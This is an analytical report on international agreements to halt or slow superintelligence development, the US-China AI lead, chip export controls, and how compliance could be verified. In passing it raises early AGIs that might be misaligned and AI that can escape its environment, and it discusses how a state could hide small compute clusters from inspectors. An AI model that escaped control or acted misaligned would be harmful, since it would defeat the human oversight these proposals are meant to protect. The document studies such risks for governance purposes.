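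*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI, proposes prohibiting superintelligence for 20 years, along with AI that improves other AI and AI that can escape its environment. National regulators would license other powerful models under an international system. In *Persuasion*, Miotti argues that governments could enforce a ban because the industry depends on so few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that make them, and Nvidia designs most of the best chips.

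Miotti also points to unusual political support. Susan Rice, a former Democratic national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both called for a prohibition in 2025. The statement they supported had tens of thousands of signatures and called for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support, as Scher and colleagues report. Signing a statement is much easier than accepting foreign inspectors, so this support shows interest in a ban more than willingness to accept its burdens.

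#### A temporary halt

Many people who fear superintelligence doubt that a ban could last. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario meant to show what governments should do. In it, the United States and China follow "Plan A" and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They declare their computing power and halt large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029, according to *AI 2040 transparency plan*. Training then resumes under a rule called Total Research Transparency, which requires companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Companies keep the models' weights private so that terrorists and secret projects can't copy them.

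The plan also covers what would happen if the agreement collapsed. *A short summary of AI 2040* explains that China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. The advisers of 1946 also relied on geography, but they wanted a collapse to leave each country with working plants, not with ruined sites as Plan A would.

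Kokotajlo's group gives two reasons against a complete halt. The first is that treaties end, and the race might then resume in worse conditions. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 60% chance of lasting 10 years but only a 36% chance of lasting 20. The second is that a long halt gives a secret project more time to succeed. The group accepts that a complete halt would be better if the agreement were stable and if training stronger models early on did little for safety.

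MIRI's researchers doubt that stronger models would help enough. Early AGIs might be unable to solve alignment quickly, or might be misaligned themselves, and making them more capable would increase the danger. Plan A also involves building many more data centres. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, acknowledges that this would speed up a renewed race if the agreement collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centres.

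Other critics focus on politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how to make computing power visible but includes no procedure for reaching decisions. Two governments could see every training run and still disagree about whether one was safe. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that monitoring can show that a country has broken a rule but can't give the country a reason to keep accepting the rule as its leaders and relative power change.

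#### A convention or a shared project

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, has sketched two proposals that he describes as work in progress. In one, a note for Forethought, he suggests that the United States promise in advance to pause the most advanced AI development for a month when an "intelligence explosion" begins. A panel of experts, guided by technical and economic measures, would decide when it had begun. Countries that also paused could send delegates to a convention to draft treaties on AI and on other problems that rapid progress could bring, such as new weapons, ownership of resources in space and the survival of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

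MacAskill argues that a month is short enough for the leader to accept and that governments could extend it. He expects leaders to understand the danger better by then and to have better AI to advise them. The plan requires the leader to be more than a month ahead, and it would help little if AI went from human level to superintelligence in days. The panel might also struggle to recognise when an explosion has begun. The pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in a year, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether that is the start of one.

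MacAskill's other idea is to let one international project build AGI and forbid everyone else from building it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models the project on Intelsat, the organisation that governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and China could join later.

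The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. Every founder could shut down the project's data centres, and each would hold part of the encrypted models, so that the United States couldn't simply take them over. The project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and would eventually build superintelligence. It would restrict who builds the most dangerous AI without setting a final limit on how capable that AI becomes. China might well see the project as the United States racing to build AI with more partners.

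| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would enforce it | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that makes general AI more capable | The United States and China, through a council and a technical body | Until leaders agree that it is safe to proceed, perhaps decades |
| Aguirre | AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once | Governments, through caps on computation and liability law | No fixed end |
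| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, self-improving AI and AI that can escape | National regulators under an international system | 20 years |
| Plan A | New training for a short time, then secret research | The United States and China, by watching each other's research | Until about 2040 |
| MacAskill's convention | The most advanced development, during a pause | The United States, with other countries that pause | One month, or longer by agreement |
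| MacAskill's shared project | The most advanced training outside the project | Member governments, through trade rules and shared off-switches | New terms by 2045, or within five years of AGI |

Some people hope that smaller countries could start an agreement. In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group launched a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks at an event that considered lessons from the Red Cross, the ban on landmines and arms control, according to GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026). The landmine treaty is encouraging in many ways, since campaigners and middle-sized countries achieved it without the United States, Russia or China. But a treaty on superintelligence would fail if the countries most able to build superintelligence stayed outside.

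The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks that binding agreements between America and China are probably impossible for now. It recommends that each country reduce risks at home for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. This could prevent many accidents, but Tan's model suggests that a country's own caution doesn't protect it from a rival's mistakes.

### Whether better algorithms would defeat the limits

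Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If research continued at that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 10²² in a little over four years. Under their limits, anyone could then train it without permission, and 16 H100s could train it in about a week instead of the two years it would take them now.

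Progress can also come suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of progress at once. An entirely different approach to AI might need few special chips.

If governments kept lowering the limits on training compute, they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong, so they conclude that an agreement has to restrict research as well. They expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects but admit that a few researchers with common hardware could be hard to detect.

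One precedent cited for controlling knowledge is the American export rules that treated encryption as a weapon until 1996. The government relaxed those rules as businesses came to need encryption, which shows how such controls can fail, and AI is worth far more to businesses than encryption was. A research ban could still slow progress considerably, since most researchers want legal and respectable jobs and new methods spread quickly when people can publish them.

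Plan A would instead steer developers towards larger training runs, which inspectors can see, and away from better algorithms, which they mostly can't. But a secret project could use every algorithm that companies published. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued instead for sharing advanced methods only among researchers with security clearance. Kokotajlo replied that this could help but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew a very efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out.

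Another suggestion in that discussion was to restrict the supply of chips heavily, so that algorithms would improve more slowly. The commenter who made it thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. None of these approaches would permanently stop algorithms from improving, so any limit on computation is a way to gain time, as Suleyman says of control over chips. That time could be shorter if AI becomes better at finding algorithms itself.

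### Who would hold the power

Governments would need considerable powers to enforce a ban. Under MIRI's draft they would track chips, interview researchers, monitor where those researchers work and examine the data that goes into larger models. Scher and colleagues agree that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because a private company might build an obedient superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it.

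That reply is persuasive if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon. It is much less persuasive to people who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI, since they would see the surveillance as a certain harm and superintelligence as a speculative one. The draft does include some protection against abuse. Members would have to offer asylum to people who reveal violations, and contracts could not stop employees from reporting them.

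Smaller countries would have little say. The United States and China could amend the treaty between themselves, and the change would bind every other member. Other countries could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. A country that objected could leave, but only by giving up its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that the two countries lead in AI and no agreement could work without them. They expect that the council might admit more members. MacAskill similarly says that the founders of his shared project would be "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", though he thinks a broader group may not be feasible.

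A shared project would concentrate power more than a halt would. Inspectors enforcing a halt would control only a ban on training powerful new models, whereas whoever controlled the only legal AGI project might control everyone else. MacAskill proposes shared off-switches and divided encryption keys to address this danger, but they would have to work even against the country that hosts half of the data centres and has the strongest army. The advisers of 1946 faced the same problem with uranium plants and could offer only warning time.

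### What a halt would cost

MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models, but it would largely stop improvement in general-purpose AI. Developers could still improve specialised systems, though probably more slowly, because general-purpose models increasingly help with that work.

Under the same simple assumptions as for a slowdown, each year of delay loses as many expected lives as a quarter-point increase in the percentage risk of extinction. A 20-year halt would therefore have to reduce the risk by more than five percentage points to save more lives than it lost. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%, so a halt would have to remove about half of it. A halt that only postponed the danger would not meet this threshold. The threshold would be lower if existing models went on saving lives during the halt, and far lower if future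 generations counted. It would be higher if AI brought large gains besides longer lives.

Plan A would give up much less. In its scenario, the economy still roughly doubles every year during the slowdown, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. But it accepts the danger of training increasingly capable models while alignment remains unsolved.

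These figures help explain why people who all take the danger seriously can prefer different agreements. On these assumptions, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could support a delay of up to four years if it removed the whole risk, but would have no reason to support a 20-year halt.

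## Would a lead last, and is China racing?

A country that agreed to slow down or stop would give up whatever it could have gained by getting ahead. Its leaders therefore need to know whether the first to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage over every rival, and whether their main rival is trying to get one.

### How a lead could turn into dominance

Rendall and colleagues describe how AI could speed up its own development by improving AI software, designing better chips, and helping factories make more of them. Software could improve fastest because it needs no new buildings. The leader could then put its AI researchers to work on weapons and the economy, as Aschenbrenner expects, until it could disarm its rivals or dictate terms to them.

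Many experts think technology could speed up this much. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the AI researchers saw at least an even chance that, within five years of AI outperforming humans on most tasks, technology would be advancing over ten times as fast.

Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas need procurement and production. A perfect design for a missile interceptor is no use until somebody has built thousands of them. A lead is therefore decisive only if the leader can turn it into military power before the follower catches up in AI. The leader could also use its AI to hold the follower back, for example by disabling its data centres. That would be quicker than rebuilding an army, but it would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state.

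### What a few months are worth

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War, in which the winners' technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The table shows how many years of progress at today's pace a short lead would equal if technology advanced faster.

| Speed of progress compared with today | Lead of three months | Lead of six months |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 months | 6 months |
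| 10 times as fast | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 40 times as fast | 10 years | 20 years |
| 80 times as fast | 20 years | 40 years |

If progress were ten times as fast as today, a two-year lead would match the lead in the Gulf War, but a three-month lead would fall far short. Three months would be enough only if progress were about 80 times as fast and factories kept up.

If progress stays near its present pace, a lead of a few months is worth much less. At METR's latest doubling time, when the leader's model can do 27-hour tasks, a follower three months behind could do tasks of about 15 hours. That gap would matter a lot to a software company, but it wouldn't let one nuclear power dictate to another.

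The table assumes that the follower speeds up in the same way a few months later. If it couldn't, because it had too few chips or the leader stopped it, the lead would also grow in calendar time. So the length of today's lead matters less than how easily a follower can keep up.

### How far behind the followers are

The clearest evidence comes from open-weight models, which outsiders can test directly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by finding the first publicly sold closed model to match its score on a combined index. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

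Moonshot's lag was only 64 days when it published the model in early November. The lag has grown by a day every day since, and it will shrink again when a better open model appears. A gap of "three months" can therefore vary by weeks depending on when it is measured.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of open-weight models behind the frontier at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. In cybersecurity, which matters more for military power, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

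The lag has stayed short even though the leaders have sped up. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. If the best open models were three months behind Anthropic's in October 2025 and had kept improving at the old pace, they would have been about seven months behind a year later. On general measures they are still three or four months behind, and the cybersecurity gap has not clearly widened either. The indexes differ, so the comparison is rough, but the open models seem to have sped up almost as much as Anthropic's.

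A model that is months behind can also be dangerous. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cybersecurity index, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A country whose AI trails a rival's would still have weapons like these.

### Why followers keep up

Part of the explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Institute for Progress estimates that America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute would by itself give it a lead of about 13 months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the institute thinks Chinese companies recover about half of that through distillation, leaving a lead of about six and a half months. China's embassy has called accusations of distillation against Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, entirely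 unfounded.

Theft could close the gap faster. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, because a rival that stole the best model would catch up immediately. The leader would then have to build a better model to regain its lead.

Both methods have limits. Distillation only works on models that the follower can query, and a company whose AI was improving itself might keep the best version for its own researchers. Raschka points out that the public figures already leave out models kept in-house. The real lead could therefore be longer than three months, and it could grow just when self-improvement made it most valuable.

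Stolen models also need chips to run on. If thousands of copies of a model do the research, the side with more chips can run more copies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* makes this point about both distilled and stolen models. A thief gets the design but still lacks most of the computing power that the leader would use to improve it.

America's advantage in chips is much larger than its advantage in models. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share has risen from 60–63% between 2022 and 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which relays Epoch's yearly figures.

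China is unlikely to make up the difference with its own chips soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Smuggling adds to China's supply, but the amount is uncertain. Epoch's estimates of the total smuggled into China through 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, and the middle estimate would be about a third of all the computing power China had.

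The evidence supports a lead of months in public models and years in chips. Followers have kept up while people directed the research and companies sold their best models within a few months of building them. Either condition could change once AI systems are rapidly improving themselves. A lasting lead is most plausible if self-improvement is very fast, needs a great deal of computing power and happens inside a company that stops releasing models. If any of these three conditions is missing, the follower will probably catch up before the leader has built much.

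Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. A single 90-day wait for safety would use up nearly all of a 93-day lead. But if Chinese companies learn partly from American models, they would slow down too when those models stopped improving. The United States might then be able to wait somewhat longer than the public gap suggests.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

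China competes hard in AI, and some American officials believe its government is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate others. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disagrees. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Rendall and colleagues broadly agree. They see none of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and say that China does not talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat America to superintelligence. They add that technology companies do much of the lobbying, and compare this to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats, though some of the people who say China is racing probably believe it.

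The American company Anthropic, for example, has argued that democracies must lead in AI, and that their main task is to avoid squandering the advantage they have. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that its preferred policies would hold back. That is a reason to check its claim carefully, but it doesn't make the claim false.

The spending figures fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs expected the largest American cloud companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026 and China's main technology companies about $102 billion. Chinese spending was growing by more than 80% a year and American spending by about 76%, so the ratio would hardly change from year to year. Brookings, an American think tank, notes that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even if China's government had taken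 over every leading AI chip that Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025, it would have had less computing power than any one of the top American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's figures.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, examines three strengths that Americans often say will let China catch up.

- **Talent.** Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Pay at leading Chinese laboratories is roughly an eighth of the American level.
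- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips.
- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same, mostly Western, material.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks Americans often mistake the ambitions in Chinese government plans for achievements. In January 2026, leaders of China's technology industry were also tempering expectations, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

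These facts show that China is behind, but they are weaker evidence about whether it wants to race. A country that was desperate to race but couldn't buy enough chips would also spend less and publish weaker models. Chinese companies' efforts to get chips are better evidence. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. ChinaTalk estimates that this would have added about as much compute as all the chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling on the scale that Epoch estimates also suggests strong demand.

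But this demand could be purely commercial, since ByteDance needs chips to choose videos for its users and to run its chatbots. There is some evidence that China is interested in superintelligence specifically. NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was starting to talk about it, though Rendall and colleagues cite this report as a contrast to their own view. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

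Chinese companies publish their best models, which is one of the better reasons to doubt that China's government is racing to build superintelligence. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would be unlikely to let its companies publish models that the Pentagon could use. Publishing makes sense for companies that are short of chips and want customers, and for a government that wants the world to use Chinese technology. Beijing could still suddenly stop companies from publishing if the models became good enough.

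The evidence therefore favours Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the Chinese government's present aims, but it doesn't settle what Chinese companies will do. Those companies copy American methods within months. If American laboratories automate AI research, Chinese ones will probably try to do the same for commercial reasons, even if their government has no plan for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that the American story of a race could provoke one.

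### What American chip policy shows

Washington's policy on chip sales indicates how seriously it takes the race. A government that believed the first country to reach superintelligence would win everything would do what it could to keep the best chips from its rival, but American policy has gone back and forth.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. A Commerce Department rule in January allowed sales case by case, and the Institute for Progress estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s in one year would give China more AI compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Rendall and colleagues cite the loosening of export controls as a sign that the American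 government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing either.

The US Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules again on 16 November 2026, during a scandal over chips diverted to China that led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to step down. According to ChinaTalk, sellers now need a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s. Chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's total compute and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. The department had also returned ByteDance's and Alibaba's applications for H200s without acting on them.

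A week after the rule came out, Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. The rule exempts chips used only to recommend content, and a company that is probably ByteDance provides 69% of the revenue of the firm that runs the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia. For now, the rule also lets Chinese companies rent chips inside the United States.

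ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10% of rented compute the rule actually blocks, China's most advanced computing would be set back a little over a month by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay would require blocking about half. The effect on models would be smaller, because Chinese companies could still learn from American models through distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that the lag could reach nine months if American companies also managed to block distillation.

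These reversals partly reflect disagreement inside the government. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the November rule, while critics accuse the commerce secretary of stalling a crackdown. The Treasury's behaviour fits Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warnings about China. The president's behaviour fits a belief that AI is a very valuable industry in which America should sell as much as it can. Another argument for selling is strategic, since Chinese companies that depend on Nvidia have less reason to help Huawei improve, but Huawei's tiny output makes this less urgent.

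Beijing could take the H200 sales as a sign that Washington isn't trying to shut China out, or the November rule as a sign that it is. Americans who want a bigger lead before they slow down would like more rules like the November one, but Qian found that nobody in Washington could say how big a lead would be enough. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants a "decisive lead", according to AEI, another think tank. Unless Washington says how big a lead it wants, China can't know when the pressure would stop.

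### What would settle these questions

The next year should be a good test of whether a lead can last. If the November rule holds and American companies block distillation, the lag of the best Chinese models should grow towards nine months, and eventually towards the 13 that the Institute for Progress would expect from chips alone. If the lag stays at three or four months, followers have other ways of keeping up, and nobody should count on a long lead. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI could also measure how many months pass between a company's own researchers having a capability and the public having it, which outsiders can't measure. If that delay grew, the public figures would increasingly understate the lead.

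Dominance also depends on turning that lead into weapons. The best evidence of whether a country can do this would be how long an AI-designed weapon takes to go from design to working unit, and whether new sensors can reliably find a rival's submarines at sea. Militaries would learn this before the public.

The most telling sign that China is racing would be secrecy. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that other countries were working on an atomic bomb because their scientists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba all stopped publishing their best models, and their researchers stopped appearing at conferences, that would be strong evidence of a state project. An order to pool chips from several companies would also be strong evidence, as would an official plan that named superintelligence as a goal and gave it a budget. If Chinese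 companies instead got more chips and used most of them to serve customers, Ó hÉigeartaigh's view would look stronger.

An American slowdown would be the most direct test of whether China is racing, but the result would be hard to interpret. Chinese models would probably improve more slowly whether or not China was racing, because their makers would have less American work to learn from. Observers would have to look at how Chinese companies used their chips, particularly whether they put more of them into automating AI research during the slowdown.

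## Could an agreement be checked and kept?

Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so governments can roughly estimate how many a rival has. Finding out what the rival does with them is much harder, and an agreement to slow down or stop would require both kinds of information.

A country that expects a large enough shared loss from AGI needs only a little confidence that its rival will comply, and even patchy inspections could provide that. But a government that sees little danger in AGI could still gain by cheating, so inspectors would have to catch its violations early.

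Depending on its terms, an agreement could require inspectors to check five things:

- how much computation goes into large training runs
- how many advanced chips each country has, and where they are
- whether declared data centres do only the work their owners report
- whether anyone is running a secret site
- whether researchers are finding better methods that need little computing power.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, describes six layers of checks for enforcing rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. If each layer had an even chance of exposing a violation, and the layers failed independently, a cheater would escape all six less than 2% of the time. But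 a government that controls the building, the staff and the power supply might defeat several layers at once, and much of the technology doesn't exist yet.

### Counting the chips

A chip registry would record where each advanced chip goes after it leaves the factory. If chips left a factory and never arrived at a declared site, inspectors would know to look for them. China makes some of its own chips, so it would also have to let inspectors into Huawei's supply chain.

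Factory monitoring has a good precedent. Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah. For 13 years, they checked what left the plants.

A registry would be much less effective at tracking chips that companies sold before it began. One per cent of Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China is about 2,900 H100s, which could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about four days. A registry could therefore account for nearly every chip in the world and still miss enough for a serious violation, unless inspectors had other ways to find them.

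No international registry of chips exists. Chip makers know their first customers, and American export licences cover some sales, but chips can change hands several times after the first sale.

### Looking from outside

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. An Nvidia H100, a chip used to train AI, uses about 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that. A site with 100,000 of these chips would draw about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes, and would need heavy power lines and large cooling equipment that can be seen from above.

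Small sites are harder to detect. The 2,900 chips in the example would draw about 4 megawatts, less than many factories use, so a government could hide them inside an ordinary industrial site. Electricity records might help if the country shared them honestly. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over several small sites, as Katzke and Futerman concede.

Outside observation has worked before. In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. But a radar is easier to judge than a data centre, because its position and direction indicate its purpose, while a picture of a data centre can't show what its chips are doing.

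### Inside a declared data centre

On-site inspectors could count the chips, check serial numbers and look at how the machines are connected. To learn what the chips are computing, they would need the kind of technical help Baker and colleagues analyse.

One method is for each chip to keep a signed record of its work, which the owner couldn't alter without invalidating the signature. Some leading AI chips already let customers confirm what software a rented machine is running. Engineers designed this feature to protect customers from dishonest cloud companies, but an inspection system would have to withstand a government that owns the chips and can take them apart in a laboratory. Older chips couldn't produce such records.

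Devices on the network cables could do a similar job for older chips. Thousands of chips training a model together exchange results constantly, while a chip answering users' questions mostly exchanges data with a few nearby chips, so their traffic looks different. The difference is less clear than it used to be, because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding its successes. Most of that work is generating answers, so the traffic looks much like that from serving customers.

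Inspectors could deal with this by having the owner store a record of everything the chips did, then rerunning random pieces of it on machines they trust. If 1% of the record were false, 100 random checks would have a 63% chance of finding at least one false piece, and 300 checks would have a 95% chance. Large models don't always give exactly the same result twice, because processors can add numbers in different orders and round them differently. The inspectors would therefore need a reliable way to tell rounding errors from cheating. Baker and colleagues examine how to repeat a model's work exactly.

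A cheater could also leave some work out of the record. Power sensors help detect this, because a chip that is supposed to be idle shouldn't be drawing full power.

The most difficult obstacle may be secrecy. A company's models and methods are worth billions, and an inspector from a rival country would be well placed to steal them. Inspectors could rerun the recorded work inside a sealed facility that reveals only whether the record is true. Both countries would then have to trust the facility and the devices on the cables, and each would suspect the other of hiding something in them. American and Russian scientists have worked for decades on the similar problem of confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design.

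The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could do some of these checks, but China has little reason to trust an American nonprofit's findings about American companies.

### People who know

Some violations, such as a few researchers finding better training methods on ordinary computers, leave little physical evidence. Inspectors would have to learn about these through interviews, job records and whistleblowers.

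Human sources exposed some of the largest violations of past agreements. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union built an enormous secret programme after signing it. Western governments learned the programme's scale after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. An Iranian exile group revealed the uranium enrichment site at Natanz in 2002.

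The Soviet programme had been running for well over a decade when Pasechnik left, so defectors can come forward late. The chance that someone talks depends on how many people know. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently. With 200 people, there is an 87% chance that somebody reports it within the year. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance with 200 people is also 18%.

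AI may weaken this method. If AI agents do more of the research, a secret project needs fewer people, and its owner can make and delete copies of an agent at will.

Whistleblowers would also need legal protection for reporting to foreign inspectors, which no country now offers. California protects some AI company employees who report serious dangers to American authorities. An employee who gave the same information to Chinese inspectors could face prosecution, and a Chinese engineer who talked to Americans would risk much harsher punishment.

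| Method | What it can find | What it misses | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | New chips that go missing | Chips sold or smuggled before it began | Only as separate company and export records |
| Satellites and power data | Very large sites | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is computing | Yes |
| On-site inspection | Undeclared chips and connections at known sites | Sites that nobody has declared or found | For nuclear and chemical plants, but not for AI |
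| Records kept by chips | Work that breaks the rules | Old chips and chips that the owner has altered | In part, for protecting customers |
| Network devices, sensors and repeated work | False reports about known clusters | Clusters without devices | Not as a system ready for use between rivals |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and research with little computing | Small groups and frightened staff | In some countries, for domestic reports |

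### What nuclear and chemical inspectors found

International inspectors have a good record at sites that governments declare and a much worse one elsewhere. Before the 1991 Gulf War, nuclear inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites and found nothing seriously wrong. After the war they discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at a complex they had been visiting.

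The International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs nuclear inspections, got broader powers as a result. Under an additional agreement it introduced in 1997, inspectors can visit more places and test for traces of nuclear material, but countries can refuse to join the agreement.

In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated plutonium only once, but chemical analysis of samples taken by inspectors showed that it had done so several times. When the inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

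Inspectors can learn about plutonium's history from its chemistry, but they can't reliably tell from a finished AI model how much computation went into it, and its owner can delete the logs. They could test what the model can do, but only if they knew it existed. Continuous monitoring therefore matters more for AI than for nuclear material, because inspectors who arrive late may find no evidence.

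Chemical weapons inspections have also worked better for declared weapons than for hidden ones. By 2023 inspectors had confirmed that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared. But Syria joined in 2013, gave up its declared stock, and then used sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017, according to international investigators. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country. In its first 25 years no member did so, partly because a member that wrongly accuses another looks foolish and can expect a demand in return.

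### What happens after a breach

Detection discourages cheating only if a penalty follows. In the version of RAND's example where breaking a promise raises a country's payoff by 14, the penalty must exceed 28 to outweigh that gain on average if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 140 if they catch one in ten.

Inspectors also have to catch violations soon enough. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that others would have time to react. With AI, they might have less time. At METR's November rate, a country that secretly kept developing AI would extend its models' time horizon by about a fifth in a month. A secret project would probably move more slowly than an open one, but an investigation that took years would still finish too late to help. The Soviet Union didn't admit that the Krasnoyarsk radar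 broke the treaty until 1989, six years after the satellites found it.

When cheating is rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose that inspectors check 500 data centres a year and one is cheating. If their test catches a cheater 90% of the time and wrongly flags 2% of honest sites, it will flag about ten honest sites, and only about one alarm in 12 will be real. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer inspection before any penalty. An agreement needs deadlines for that inspection, or a cheater could take advantage of the delay.

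Penalties for past violations have mostly failed to restore compliance:

- North Korea faced sanctions and still tested a bomb in 2006.
- After the investigators blamed Syria for the 2017 attack, Russia used its Security Council veto to stop their work from continuing.
- The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the 1987 treaty banned. Russia denied it, and five years later the United States left the treaty.

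Agreements can also collapse when inspectors report that everyone is complying. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was meeting the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal, but President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018. Iran then enriched uranium far beyond those limits. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the next month Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors.

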